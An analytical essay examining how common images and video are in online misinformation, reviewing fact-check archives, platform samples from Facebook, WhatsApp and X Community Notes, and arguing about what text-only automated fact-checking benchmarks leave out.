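# Images and video in online misinformation, and what text-only fact-checking benchmarks leave out

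## The argument and the background it needs

Automated fact-checking is the attempt to build software that does some or all of the work of finding claims worth checking, retrieving evidence, giving a verdict and explaining it. Research on it developed around written claims, but many of the falsehoods that people meet online come with a photograph or a video. A number of researchers in the field now argue that text-only tests measure the wrong thing. Their argument draws on psychology and marketing research as well as computer science, and it depends on a few terms that authors use in different ways.

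One ordinary example of image misinformation is a TikTok post from 11 September 2026. It showed a photograph of a person falling from a high building, set to music, with the words "we remember 911". The photograph is real, but an Associated Press photographer took it in Lahore, Pakistan, during a fire in a government office building that killed 25 people. The fact-checking site Lead Stories, in *Photo Is NOT From World Trade Center On 9/11* (2026), found the uncropped version in a Fox News article from May 2013.

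Nothing in the caption is false, since people do remember the attacks of 2001. The photograph is a genuine news picture apart from the crop, so a program that looks for traces of editing in the pixels would find nothing. Pairing the two creates the falsehood, and to catch it somebody has to find out where the picture came from. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of fact-checked claims led from Google, calls this a context manipulation. In a content manipulation, somebody edits or synthesises what the image shows.

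Sometimes the words make a definite claim but depend on the image for their meaning. A sentence like "this is the gunman" is neither true nor false until one knows whom "this" refers to. In November 2026, social media users shared a photograph of a man with a "refugees welcome" banner and said he was the gunman who had killed six people in a Krakow market square. Full Fact's *Man pictured at anti-racism march is not the Krakow gunman* (2026) reported that the gunman had died after the attack, and that a Polish outlet had spoken to the man in the picture, who had joined a march in Łódź in March. The same problem occurs with video. Users shared a clip of crowds on Edgware Road in London as if it were recent, but Full Fact's *Footage of London disorder was filmed after World Cup match in July* (2026) reported that it dated from July, after Morocco lost to France in the World Cup.

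### Fact-checkers and the archive they leave

Fact-checkers such as Lead Stories and Full Fact, a British charity, pick a claim that someone else has made public, look for evidence, and publish an article that gives the claim, a verdict and the reasons. *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026), produced for the Duke Reporters' Lab, reports 437 active fact-checking projects in 116 countries and 70 languages as of 1 June 2026. Ten projects had opened during 2025, and more than thirty had stopped posting. Software has attracted interest because money is short and the work is slow. A typical claim and its article take about a day, according to a 2015 estimate that *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking* (Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues, 2023) repeats.

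This work also gives researchers a machine-readable archive. ClaimReview is code that fact-checkers add to an article so that search engines and other programs can recognise it as a fact check and pick out the claim and the verdict. Fact-checkers have used it since 2015, according to Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025). By July 2025 they had tagged more than 250,000 articles, according to the journalism nonprofit Poynter (2025). Dufour and colleagues drew their claims from this archive, as did Akhtar and colleagues.

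The format's claim field holds text, which matters for anything researchers build on the format. Full Fact's *Basic Usage of Claim Review* notes that Google advised keeping this short summary of the claim under 75 characters. In the Krakow case, a program that reads only this field gets a sentence about an image but not the image itself.

In June 2025 Google (2025) announced that it would stop showing ClaimReview summaries in its search results, because its analysis had found they were not commonly used. Full Fact objected that people searching would no longer see the claim and the conclusion next to the link. The markup remains an open standard, and software can still query the collected fact checks through Google's *Fact Check Tools API*, but fact-checkers now have less reason to add new ones.

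### From a post to a verdict

In 2023, Akhtar and colleagues set out the steps of automated fact-checking, extending an older scheme made for text. Their framework covers four modalities, or forms of information: text, image, audio and video. Systems have changed a good deal since then, but the steps are still a convenient way to describe them.

First, software has to find posts containing claims that can be checked and are important enough to check. For media other than text, Akhtar and colleagues add a step they call extraction, because the claim may be spoken in a recording, printed on a meme, or left for the viewer to infer. Nobody wrote in the TikTok post that the photograph showed the World Trade Center, so a system would have to assemble that claim from the caption, the hashtags and the picture before checking it.

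The next step is to gather evidence. Some systems examine only the item itself, for instance the camera data stored with a photograph or mismatches between a video and its transcript. Others search outside it. For a picture like the one from Lahore, the obvious tool is a reverse image search, which takes an image as the query and returns pages that carry the same or a similar image. The evidence can be in a different modality from the claim, as in the Lahore case, where a caption and some news reports from 2013 provided much of the evidence that settled it.

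The verdict in this framework then has up to three parts: whether somebody has manipulated the content, whether it is out of its proper context, and whether the claim is true given the evidence. These judgments can differ for the same post. A detector of manipulated images would correctly pass the Lahore photograph, but the post would still mislead. The last stage is justification, in which the system marks the misleading part of the post, writes an explanation, or points to the evidence it relied on.

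Newer systems combine several of these steps into one. *AIC CTU@AVerImaTeC* (Drchal, 2026) describes a system that runs one reverse image search for each attached picture and sends one query per claim to a language model that accepts images.

### Media-based claims and image-text claims

Akhtar and colleagues use "multimodal" both for claims that combine modalities and for purely written claims checked against non-text evidence, such as a chart. A count of "multimodal claims" therefore depends on whether it includes the second group.

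Dufour and colleagues use a stricter test, which they call material relevance. A claim is media-based if removing the image, video or audio would make it incoherent, take away its evidence, make it significantly less effective or eliminate it altogether. A claim with an unrelated or purely decorative picture does not qualify. The Lahore post clearly passes, because without the photograph only a remembrance is left. A written falsehood about a vaccine under a stock photograph of a syringe would probably fail. To decide whether a claim would be "significantly less effective", the person labelling it has to guess at its effect on readers. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that the judgement is partly subjective, and say that they reached consensus after several rounds of trial labelling.

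An image-text claim is a written statement and one or more images, judged together. According to Drchal, its truth depends on the statement, what the images show, whether they are authentic or edited, and whether they appear in the right context.

Media-based claims and image-text claims overlap, but they are not the same. The Edgware Road clip is media-based but is not an image-text claim, because it is a video. A meme with its whole message printed on the picture is also media-based, but whether it is an image-text claim depends on whether the printed words count as a separate statement. The share of claims that are media-based therefore can't be used as the share that an image-text benchmark would cover.

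### Why benchmarks matter

A benchmark is a standard set of test items with known answers and a scoring rule. In fact-checking, the items are claims and the answers are verdicts, often with evidence that human annotators collected. A text-only benchmark has written claims but no images, video or audio. FEVER, one of the best known, consists of claims constructed from Wikipedia articles.

Researchers use benchmarks to compare systems, so they tend to build whatever raises the score. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent competition whose organisers wanted systems to find proper evidence rather than merely guess the verdict. They counted a verdict as correct only if its evidence matched the annotators' evidence well enough, so teams worked on finding evidence. One re-scraped web pages that the organisers'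 scraper had failed to read, and another added a second reverse image search engine.

Conversely, a team gains nothing on a text-only benchmark by adding reverse image search, even though it would help a fact-checker checking the Lahore photograph. This is the main worry behind the complaint about text-only benchmarks, because a poor match between test and task would matter little if nobody optimised for the test.

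### The argument in four premises

Cao and colleagues give the argument in a few sentences at the start of their account of the competition. Cao had already made it with other co-authors in 2025, to explain the need for the AVerImaTeC dataset of image-text claims on which the competition ran. Taken apart, it has four premises:

1. Most online claims are multimodal (about 80%), and images are the commonest medium. The source cited is the survey by Dufour and colleagues.
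2. Media make a claim seem more credible. The source is Newman and colleagues (2012), a psychology study of photographs that accompany a claim without proving it.
3. Media increase exposure, meaning that more people see the claim. The source is Li and Xie (2020), *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?*, a marketing study of images and social media engagement.
4. Existing benchmarks for automated fact-checking are almost wholly textual. Here Cao and colleagues cite the benchmarks themselves.

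If all four claims are true, the field has been testing its systems on the smaller part of the problem and leaving out misinformation with images and video, which people are more likely to see and believe.

The first and fourth premises together are enough to show a mismatch between the benchmarks and real misinformation. The second and third make the mismatch more serious, but if both turned out to be weak, a milder form of the complaint would still stand. The first premise contains two claims, one about how often images or video appear and one about which medium is most common, and one could be right and the other wrong. The claim about which medium is most common matters in practice because it is the reason for building a benchmark around still images rather than video.

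Akhtar and colleagues had already used the middle two premises in 2023, with the same two citations, and added that generative models had made such material easy to produce. Akhtar and colleagues cite Li and Xie for faster spread and higher engagement, while Dufour and colleagues cite them for engagement and Cao and colleagues cite them for exposure. Engagement means likes, shares and comments on a post, whereas exposure means how many people saw it. The two often go together, but evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the other.

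The four premises also leave out a step. To conclude that text-only benchmarks test the wrong thing, one needs some reason to think that images change what a system has to do. A benchmark without pictures can still rank systems in the right order if those that do best on written claims also do best on claims with images. And a fact-checker can refute a claim from its words alone, even if the claim depends on a picture for its effect. The Lahore and Krakow cases are reasons to think that images change the task, but two cases cannot show how common such claims are.

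### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on these points comes from very different kinds of sources. Archives of fact checks are large and go back years, so they are good for studying trends, but they contain only what fact-checkers chose to check. Dufour and colleagues say they cannot assert that their archive, which is only in English, matches misinformation at large. Samples of posts from a platform are closer to what people see there, but they cover one platform and one period, and they depend on someone being able to judge which posts are false. In experiments on belief, the researcher decides who sees the picture, so a difference between the groups is an effect of the picture, though the setting is artificial. Engagement data record what users really did, but posts with images differ from posts without them in many other ways, including who wrote them. Inspecting the benchmarks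 shows what they contain, but not whether their omissions do harm. Researchers can test that by removing the image and measuring how far a system's performance falls, or by making the system find its own evidence on the web and seeing where it fails. The result still applies only to those systems on that set of claims.

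## Counts from fact-checkers' archives

The first premise, about how common images and video are, rests on the survey by Dufour and colleagues. They had people review well over a hundred thousand fact checks and record whether each false claim relied on an image, a video or a recording. The method is fairly sound for what they set out to count. Most of the problems come from later papers, which have summarized the results so briefly that their meaning changed.

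### How Dufour and colleagues counted

The collection contains English-language fact checks with ClaimReview markup from 166 websites. Snopes supplied the most, 15,751, followed by PolitiFact with 14,241. A few date from the 1990s, but most were published after the markup was introduced in 2016, and the collection ends in November 2023. The first round of labelling covered 135,838 claims. The paper also gives a total of 135,862, apparently because 24 claims dropped out when the team discarded some early labels and then found that the fact checks had gone offline.

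Eighty-three raters in India and the United States did the labeling, and each group mostly received fact checks from its own country. They had to treat the fact check as true and set aside their own opinions. This kept the labels consistent, but a rater who saw an obviously AI-generated picture did not record it as one unless the fact-checker had said so.

The team split the labelling into stages to avoid overloading the raters. In the first stage, a rater set aside any fact check that covered several claims or did not find the claim false, and applied the material relevance test to the rest. If a claim passed as media-based, the rater noted the medium and looked for a link to the original post or an archived copy. In a later stage, raters identified each image in the claims that relied on several media items.

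In the last two stages, raters answered dozens of questions about individual images. These stages covered 32,320 pairings of a claim with its only image and 14,282 pairings from claims with several media items. Raters used only images from the original post or its archived copy, because fact-checkers often stamp a warning across the version they publish.

The 80% figure comes from the first stage, where only 46.3% of the claims received more than one label and the rest depend on one person's judgement. The image findings were checked more, since 84.9% of the single-image pairings have at least two labels, but they cover only posts that somebody could still find online.

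### Four claims in five, and the move to video

The share of the claims that rely on media fell between 2017 and 2019, then stayed at about 80%. Dufour and colleagues do not know why it fell, but suggest that fact-checkers may have changed their priorities.

The mix of media changed much more. Images were the most common for years, but video overtook them in 2022 and appeared in more than 60% of media-based claims by the end of the survey. Multiplying that percentage by the share of claims that involved media gives a rough estimate that close to half of all the false claims involved video in late 2023. At most about a third relied on media without any video, and an image-text benchmark can represent only those claims.

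A claim can rely on both a video and an image, so the two could overlap enough for images to remain more common. This is very unlikely, because only 5,133 claims, under 4% of the archive, went forward as having several media items. Dufour and colleagues also describe video as the most common medium of recent years in their conclusion.

They are more cautious about the cause. The running total of image claims kept growing at much the same rate while the total for video rose sharply, which suggests to them that fact-checkers put their extra capacity into video. People may also have posted more false videos. A count of fact checks cannot show which happened, because either change would produce the same curve.

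### What later papers made of the figures

The survey did not find that "approximately 80% of online claims are multimodal" or that images are the most prevalent media type, although Cao, Ding and colleagues (2025) wrote both in *AVERIMATEC* and Cao and colleagues repeated them in 2026.

The first error is in the denominator. The survey's 80% is a share of English-language fact checks that found a claim false. The survey did not sample online claims in general, a far larger set, much of which is true or of no interest to fact-checkers.

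Even for false claims alone, the figure applies beyond the archive only if fact-checkers are equally likely to pick claims with and without media. Suppose they are *k* times as likely to check a false claim if it relies on media. If 80% of the false claims they check are media-based, the media-based share of all false claims is 4/(4 + *k*). That is 80% if *k* = 1, 67% if *k* = 2, and 50% if *k* = 4. If fact-checkers instead favour politicians' spoken and written statements, *k* could be one half, which would raise the share to 89%. The archive can't be used to estimate *k*, but most false claims would be plain text only if fact-checkers favoured media by more than four to one, a fairly strong preference.

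The 80% figure has a smaller problem of the same kind. Dufour and colleagues removed duplicate images before describing the types of image, but they calculated the 80% by treating each fact check as one claim, so a viral picture that eight organisations debunked seems to count eight times.

*DEFAME* (Braun, Rothermel and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a fact-checking system, properly limits the figure to fact-checked claims, stating that about 80% of the claims "checked by professional fact-checkers" are multimodal. *VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, also limits the figure to fact-checked claims but gives it as "up to 80%", which changes an average into a maximum. The group then treated 80% as a maximum when building its benchmark.

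The second slip is that both AVerImaTeC papers use the present tense when they call images the most common medium. Images led until 2022, and may still lead across the whole archive since the 1990s, but the survey's own summary of findings reports the change to video. The papers could reasonably justify a benchmark of still images on other grounds, since such images remain common and take less storage and computation than video.

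### Whether misinformation is "increasingly" multimodal

Cao and colleagues also describe online misinformation as "increasingly media-heavy". Dufour and colleagues hypothesized that media would be pervasive in misinformation and grow over time. They found that it was pervasive but did not grow, at least from 2019 to 2023. On this evidence, the misinformation that fact-checkers look at was already mostly multimodal in 2019 and stayed that way, while video took over from images.

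Some newer evidence suggests a rise. Rothermel and colleagues gathered about 398,000 ClaimReview entries from 2016 to March 2026 and processed a large part of them with language models. In the data before they balanced the benchmark, the share of claims with media increases over time, with the largest increase in video.

The upward trend may well be genuine, but its size is uncertain because of how the researchers collected the claims. Their software tries to download the original post for each entry, and it discarded about 105,000 entries for which it could not retrieve one. The researchers acknowledge that claims with media drop out more often than text-only claims because the media have gone missing. Older posts have had more time to vanish, so the earlier years probably lost more of their media-based claims, which alone would produce an upward trend. The researchers also improved the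 download software in the first quarter of 2026, which raised the success rate for that quarter.

Their released benchmark contains 8,692 images and 5,334 videos, but these totals don't show which medium appears in more claims today, so they don't refute the survey's ranking. They count files, and one claim can have up to four. The benchmark also goes back to 2020, when images were still more common, and leaves out videos longer than five minutes.

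### What is false about the images

The detailed stages of the survey covered only images, so the types below give little information about video. Dufour and colleagues sorted images by how they helped to mislead, and an image could belong to more than one type.

Context manipulations were the largest group at every point with enough data. One image supposedly showed the Tower One Hotel in Nakuru, Kenya, but the building was the Marina Bay Sands in Singapore. Another supposedly showed the world's smallest bird, a tropical hummingbird, but the object was a chickadee figurine. A third showed legible fuel prices on a display, but the display was in test mode.

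Raters noted whether the false detail was about the date, the place, the identity of a person or object, or the circumstances. About 40% of context manipulations fitted none of these categories, partly because the definitions were strict.

Text-based images came second. In these, the whole claim is in the words on the image, and the rest of the picture does not affect it. One image that Dufour and colleagues reproduce carries the claim that cannabis oil and vitamin B17 destroy cancer cells and that the US drug regulator has banned both.

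Content manipulations were the smallest group. An image counted only if the change looked like part of the original scene. Examples include a shark added to a flooded subway, an aircraft with the "Singapore Airlines" on its side replaced, and a false headline in the banner of a television news broadcast. The group also includes images made wholly or partly by generative AI.

Dufour and colleagues point out that the order of the three groups follows the effort each requires. A false caption takes no image editing, adding text to the image takes a little, and a convincing alteration takes more.

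Text also appears on many images outside the text-based group. Character-recognition software found text in about 80% of the images (unrelated to the other 80% figure). That count includes any legible text, such as shop signs, but raters usually judged the text relevant to the false claim. In more than half of the context manipulations, the false context was written on the image. Dufour and colleagues call these self-contextualising images and note that they are easy to share because nobody has to retype the claim.

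That majority may be too high, since the definition includes loose connections. One example is a portrait of a woman under text complaining that Joe Biden had blocked the first Black woman nominated to the US Supreme Court. The woman is Janice Rogers Brown, a judge whom Republicans considered for the court but never nominated. The text does not state that the portrait shows the nominee, so viewers have to infer it.

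This complicates the case against text-only benchmarks, because text-only methods could handle some of the 80% if software first extracted the text from the images. A text-based image counts as media-based, but a system that can read its text and treat it as a written claim has most of what it needs. Text extraction does not help much with a self-contextualising image, because the system can read the caption but still has to determine what the photograph shows.

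### Why a pixel detector misses a false caption

Much research on fake images studies forensic detectors, which would not flag a picture like the one from Lahore. A camera leaves a fairly regular pattern of noise across a photograph, and saving the file compresses the whole picture in a regular way. If somebody pastes in a shark, the noise or compression around it may not match the rest, and software can detect the difference. Generative models also leave traces in the images they produce.

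An unaltered photograph has no such mismatch. A detector that takes only the pixels has to give the same answer for the same file, whether the caption beside it is true or false. The photograph of the Marina Bay Sands is genuine both above a hotel advertisement in Singapore and above a false claim about Kenya. More training on pixels cannot separate the two uses, because the information that distinguishes them is outside the image.

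Adding text to an image alters its pixels, but many people put true captions on photographs, so detecting overlaid text would not show that the text is false. Screenshots are also difficult for the detector because they resize and recompress the picture, which can erase the traces it looks for. Photographs of screens are harder still, because a real camera took them and their noise is authentic even if the picture on the screen is fake. Such images made up less than 5% of those in the survey.

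Reverse image search does work for false captions. Many of the fact checks about images mention one, and nearly all of those report that it succeeded, but Dufour and colleagues warn that fact-checkers probably leave failed searches out of their articles. They think software could detect false dates and places in at least some cases if it had other documents with the same image, but they call the general problem open.

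AI-generated images, by contrast, have no earlier original for a search to find, and forensic traces are more useful for detecting them. In 2023, fact checks of altered images became less likely to show the original picture, possibly in part because AI images were growing more common. How much weight a benchmark should give to image search and to forensic skill therefore depends on the mix of fakes, which has changed since the survey ended.

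### The rise of AI-generated images

Until early 2023, AI-generated images made up a tiny share of the content manipulations in the survey. By November they were nearly as common as altered text or ordinary photo editing. But content manipulations as a whole were still the smallest of the three groups, outnumbered by context manipulations, and the share of claims that relied on images continued to fall as video grew.

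Some of the rise came from fact-checkers paying more attention to AI images. Dufour and colleagues calculated the average number of fact checks per image, which they call the "Hype Index". For AI images it spiked around March 2023, when a picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and it soon fell back to the level for other edited images. They think that fact-checkers found AI images especially worth covering that spring, and also that there were more of them. However, the survey missed any AI image that the fact-checker had failed to identify as AI-generated, because raters had to follow the fact check.

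Later counts are much higher. According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, AI-generated false content makes up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Rothermel and colleagues used language models to label claims in fact checks from many countries, and found that AI-generated media accounted for more than 25% of claims by the last quarter of 2025. The two figures are close, although Full Fact's comes from a single British organisation. In Rothermel and colleagues' tests, agreement between the models and human annotators was 72.8% on whether an image or video was authentic, compared with more than 90% for each of the other judgements, so the true share could easily be well above or below 25%.

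A count of AI items also does not measure how much they matter. Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK*, produced with the University of Westminster, covers 112 items that circulated in the UK between January 2025 and March 2026 and together had tens of millions of views. The researchers judged that 94 gave a substantively false or misleading impression, while the other 18 were inaccurate only in some narrow respect.

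They then used a model of harm from an earlier Westminster project to judge whether each item could plausibly cause or contribute to specific consequences such as unrest, financial loss or damage to health. They found substantive potential for this in 46 items and little or none in 66, even though the set was put together to study harm.

The report acknowledges that its 112 items are a snapshot, so the percentages can't be applied to AI content in general. The items also include fabricated audio and false statements from chatbots. "AI-generated" and "visual" are different categories, so a count of one is at best a loose guide to the other.

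### A count in which text comes first

One recent count seems to contradict the survey. The *Yearly Fact Check Intelligence Report* (2026) by ImageWhisperer, a site that helps people check images, covers 3,876 claims from 49 fact-checking organisations, nearly all of them from January to May 2026. Its most common type is "fabricated text claim", with 948 claims, or 24%.

ImageWhisperer's method is clear enough that the figure can be used with some care. It ran more than 65 searches on Google's collection of fact checks, with English results first, merged reports of the same claim, and had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model assign each claim a type. Text comes first largely because the list has one big category for invented written claims and more than a dozen small ones for images and video. Together, the visual categories, including fake screenshots, contain 2,373 claims, or 61%.

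The 61% is still well below 80%, and several things could explain the gap. ImageWhisperer has no material relevance test, and it counts a claim once however many organisations checked it. The claim field in ClaimReview also holds only text, so the model may have classified some claims about pictures as purely written. However, the search terms included "viral", "fake" and "deepfake", which would tend to bring in images and video and so raise the figure. I would treat the 61% as a rough, lower figure from a weaker method, and as reasonable support for the view that most fact-checked falsehoods involve media.

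In the same list, old media in a new context and other out-of-context media account for 1,124 claims, while AI-generated images, AI-generated videos, deepfakes and other manipulated media account for 1,123. Content manipulations were the smallest of the three groups of images in the 2023 survey. If the model's labels are roughly right, they are now about as common as context manipulations. Part of this rise is due to the "deepfake" search term and part to the inclusion of video. Still, nothing in the newer counts suggests that false captions on real pictures have gone away.

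Akhtar and colleagues also report a low share, with 20.07% of claims in image form. This figure covers images alone, so it doesn't contradict the 80%. The share can differ widely depending on whether one counts claims that rely on any media or only claims that are images.

### What fact-checkers choose to check

Besides money and staff, arrangements with platforms influence which claims a fact-checker takes on. From 2016 Meta paid fact-checking organisations in many countries to review posts on Facebook and Instagram, where photographs and videos are common. Of the places to which Rothermel and colleagues traced the claims in their benchmark, 38.4% were on Facebook and 20.5% on X. Every other platform was below 6%, including TikTok and YouTube, which are almost entirely video. If fact-checkers spend less time on TikTok and YouTube than users do, the archives may understate video's share of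 misinformation.

Borenstein, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *MMMMM*, used a vision-language model to sort images by how they mislead, both in 26,979 posts that X users had flagged through Community Notes and in a sample of professional fact checks from the survey by Dufour and colleagues. Mismatches between image and context were the most common type in the fact checks. In the flagged posts, the most common type was the "slanted" image, which gives a distorted impression without being out of context. One such post shared a news report that Apple and Google had blocked the DeepSeek app in Italy and some other countries, but the text above it announced a ban on all their devices.

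When human judges checked the model's labels on the flagged posts, 79.3% were correct, so the exact shares are unreliable. The periods also differ, with the flagged posts running to January 2026, and the survey sample left out purely decorative images. But the change at the top of the ranking is large, and it makes sense. A fact-checker can show that a photograph is from the wrong country by finding an earlier copy. An exaggeration is more arguable, and a busy organisation may well skip it. Context manipulations may therefore dominate partly because they are easier to disprove.

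Ordinary users ask for a different mix of checks. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests from early 2026 in which people on X asked the platform's chatbot, Grok, to verify a post. Only 5% of the answered requests were about whether an image or video was authentic, and 89.8% were about whether the post's claims were true.

The 5% could greatly understate how often people doubt images, because the search behind the sample looked for phrases such as "is this true" and "fact-check this". Somebody who suspects a picture is more likely to ask "is this real?" or "is this AI?", and the search would have missed those requests. A question about a real photograph with a false caption could also have been counted as a question about a statement.

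The survey by Dufour and colleagues is also limited to English fact checks. According to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), English accounted for 31.6% of 214,646 ClaimReview claims from 2019 to April 2024, ahead of Arabic at 13.7% and Spanish at 10.6%. An English-only survey therefore leaves out about two thirds of that archive. Dufour and colleagues expect media and manipulations to follow different trends in other languages. Their ten largest sources include Indian publishers such as BOOM and Factly, so the survey's coverage extends beyond the United States.

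Missing posts cause a subtler bias. Platforms remove some misinformation, and Dufour and colleagues expect them to remove the most harmful or fast-spreading posts first. If nobody archived such a post, its image never reached the detailed stages. The findings on types of image may therefore overrepresent milder falsehoods that stayed online.

These counts give every fact check equal weight, however many people saw the claim. Dufour and colleagues presume that fact-checkers choose claims at least roughly in proportion to their impact, which is plausible, since a false claim that nobody has noticed is rarely worth a day's work. But they did not measure views or shares. The 80% figure would understate how much of the misinformation people see involves media if videos spread further than written claims, and overstate it if a few written rumours reach most of the audience. Finding out requires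 samples of posts from the platforms and records of how many people saw them.

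## Samples of posts taken from platforms

The survey by Dufour and colleagues contains only claims that a fact-checker had found false, so it can't show the base rate, which is the proportion of ordinary posts with pictures that mislead. To estimate that rate, researchers have to sample from everything people posted and judge each item. Judging is slow, so these samples are far smaller than the archives.

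### Political images on Facebook in 2020

The best-known estimate for images comes from *Visual Misinformation on Facebook* (Yang, Davis and Hindman, *Journal of Communication*, 2023), which covers August to October 2020, the three months before the US presidential election. The researchers took the most widely followed political pages and public groups in the United States and kept those that had posted at least one image of a leading political figure. These 14,532 pages and 11,454 groups had published more than 13 million image posts, which the researchers estimate drew at least 94% of all engagement with political image posts on US public pages and groups.

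They drew 4,000 image posts at random from this collection and identified 1,000 that were about US politics. Of those, 226 contained misinformation, which is the source of the "nearly one in four" that people quote. Allowing for sampling error alone, the true figure would be between 20% and 25%. This figure covers political images on public pages and groups, not family photographs or what friends post to each other.

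Two of the study's authors coded the posts. They counted a post as misinformation if it promoted an unsubstantiated conspiracy theory, repeated part of a known disinformation campaign, made a false claim, or put facts in a context that would mislead an average news consumer. They read the text around the image, checked the date and source, and used reverse image search. The first version of the study left out satire. The published version counted a joke if viewers would probably have to accept a falsehood to find it funny, as quoted in *On Facebook, Visual Misinfo Widespread, Highly Asymmetric Across Party Lines* (Hendrix, 2023). The total is 226 in both versions. In a reliability check on the 100 most shared images from pages, the coders agreed on more than 90% of posts, but these may have been easier to judge than a random post.

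The misleading posts fell into four groups: doctored images, memes with misleading text, real images with false captions, and screenshots of misleading text. One widely posted picture supposedly showed the Fox News anchor Chris Wallace with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, but the man with him was George Clooney. The other three groups together outnumbered doctored images. The study did not require the picture to matter to the false claim, so a post could count even if the claim would have worked just as well without the picture.

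About 39% of the 516 right-leaning posts contained misinformation, compared with 5% of the 413 left-leaning ones. In a second sample of 1,000 posts, all showing political figures, 176 of 588 right-leaning posts (30%) and 20 of 326 left-leaning posts (6%) contained misinformation. Coders could see which side an image favoured, so their own politics could have affected borderline cases. But a gap this large, which also appeared among the most shared images, is hard to explain by bias in those cases.

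### Why counts of fake-news links miss images

Earlier studies mostly concluded that misinformation was a small part of what people share. Grinberg and colleagues (2019), for example, estimated that 6.7% of the political links people shared on Twitter around the 2016 election led to fake-news sites. Yang and colleagues argue that such studies undercount misinformation, because counting links misses memes and miscaptioned photographs that don't link to a fake-news site. The earlier Facebook studies also looked at individual users rather than public pages, although a page can have millions of followers and a user at most 5,000 friends.

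Texas A&M's *Visual Misinformation Is Widespread On Facebook*, an article for general readers, puts image posts at roughly 40% of all Facebook posts and calls them the most common type. An earlier version of the study puts them at more than 25% of non-video posts on pages. Leaving out videos should make the image share larger, so the two figures probably cover different sets of posts. Groups may account for much of the difference, since they supplied about five times as many of the image posts as pages did.

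The argument about links is convincing, but the researchers also conclude that images on public pages and groups are probably the largest source of misinformation on Facebook. Their data can't establish this because they didn't code a matching sample of links, written posts or videos. The 6.7% and 23% figures are also based on different definitions. Studies of links classify articles by publisher, so they count a true article on a fake-news site as misinformation and miss a false one on a respectable site.

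### WhatsApp groups in India and Brazil

WhatsApp encrypts its messages, so outsiders cannot draw a random sample of them. For *Images and Misinformation in Political Groups*, Garimella and Eckles (2020) instead joined more than 5,000 public groups about Indian politics. They collected over five million messages between October 2018 and June 2019, which included a general election. About 41% of the messages were text, 35% were images and 17% were video.

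Three journalists labelled 2,500 of the 1.6 million images, 500 of them chosen at random and the other 2,000 the most shared. They could read the surrounding chat and run a reverse image search. Garimella and Eckles then weighted the results to correct for the extra popular images, and estimated that about 13% of the images shared were misinformation. (Adding up the two relevant categories in their estimate for shares gives 14.3%.)

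The journalists could not quickly settle whether another 42% of the images were false. The paper's summary gives the rate as "up to 13%", and *WhatsApp Tiplines and Multilingual Claims in the 2021 Indian Assembly Elections* (2025) repeats the phrase, but 13% is closer to a minimum. If the unsettled images were false as often as the settled ones, the rate would be about 25%.

The journalists found existing fact checks debunking images that accounted for only 3.2 of the 14.3 percentage points. An archive of fact checks would therefore have contained less than a quarter of the misleading images in these groups. The journalists worked fast and may have missed some fact checks, but the result is still useful evidence of how much the archives leave out.

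The types of image resemble those in the archives. Old images taken out of context made up about 34% of the misinformation, memes with false quotes or statistics 30%, and photoshopped images 10%. However, the groups were not politically balanced. Nearly a quarter belonged to the governing BJP or to religious groups loosely supporting it, and only 5% belonged to the opposition Congress party.

In *A Dataset of Fact-Checked Images Shared on WhatsApp*, Reis, Melo and colleagues (2020) describe a related collection from Brazil's 2018 election and India's 2019 election. They computed a digital fingerprint of each image, which still matches after cropping or small amounts of added text, and compared it with those of images from fact-checking sites. They also used reverse image search and, for India, the same journalists' labels. They found 135 misleading images from Brazil and 897 from India. Garimella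 and Eckles worked on both projects and the Indian data overlap, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence about India.

A companion paper, *Can WhatsApp Benefit from Debunked Fact-Checked Stories to Reduce Misinformation?* (Reis, Melo and colleagues, 2020), looks only for images that fact-checkers had debunked. Its Brazilian data contain 34,109 images, counting repeats, and its Indian data about 810,000. Debunked images were shared 2,209 times in Brazil (about 6.5%) and 2,944 times in India (about 0.4%). The Indian percentage is far below the 13% that journalists found in much the same kind of group. Fact-checkers never look at most images, and the altered copies they publish are harder to match. The paper focuses on timing. Of the shares of debunked images, 40.7% in Brazil and 82.2% in India came after the debunking.

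Public political groups may differ from the private groups where most people talk. For *Global Patterns of Viral Content on WhatsApp*, Garimella, Cintaqia and colleagues (2024) asked volunteers to donate messages from private groups, and kept 1,391 that WhatsApp had marked as "forwarded many times". Misinformation made up over 25% of these in India, 30% in Indonesia and 10% in Colombia. The Indian volunteers were 31 Hindu men from one village, and the Indonesian volunteers were students. These rates cover heavily forwarded messages in any medium, so they are best compared with the rate for the most shared images in the earlier Indian study, about 26% of which were misinformation.

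### Community Notes

Community Notes, which began in 2021, lets users of X attach a correction to a post. Other users rate the note, and X displays it once enough raters from different political sides find it helpful. The public data go back to the beginning and contain over two million notes, far more than a team of coders could produce.

The public files are hard to use for questions about images because, as Borenstein and colleagues point out, they don't include the posts or show which ones contain media. The form that note-writers fill in, reproduced in *Request a Note* (2025), has a box for a digitally altered photo or video but none for a genuine photo with a false caption. A writer correcting the Lahore photograph might tick "outdated information" or "missing important context", but people also tick these boxes for posts that contain only text.

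In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) began with 1,806,168 notes, up to January 2026, whose writers had called the post misleading. They searched these for words such as "photo", "screenshot", "clip" and "footage" to find notes about images or video. After retrieving the posts that were still online, they had 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for video.

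Video leads images by about 30% in these numbers, which fits the survey's finding that video overtook images in fact checks from 2022. Some of the lead may come from the method. Video led by 19% before the researchers retrieved the posts. According to the supplement to *The Synthetic Media Shift*, they dropped image entries whose posts had no image, but they describe no similar check for videos. The numbers also count notes rather than posts, and a post can have several notes.

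The dataset can't show how common media are among misleading posts. The two keyword searches together matched at most 14% of the notes, but they would miss a note such as "This is Lahore in 2013", which contains none of the keywords. The keywords are also all English, while people write notes in many languages. The 14% therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the 80% from fact checks. The data also leave out posts that nobody flagged, so they provide no base rate.

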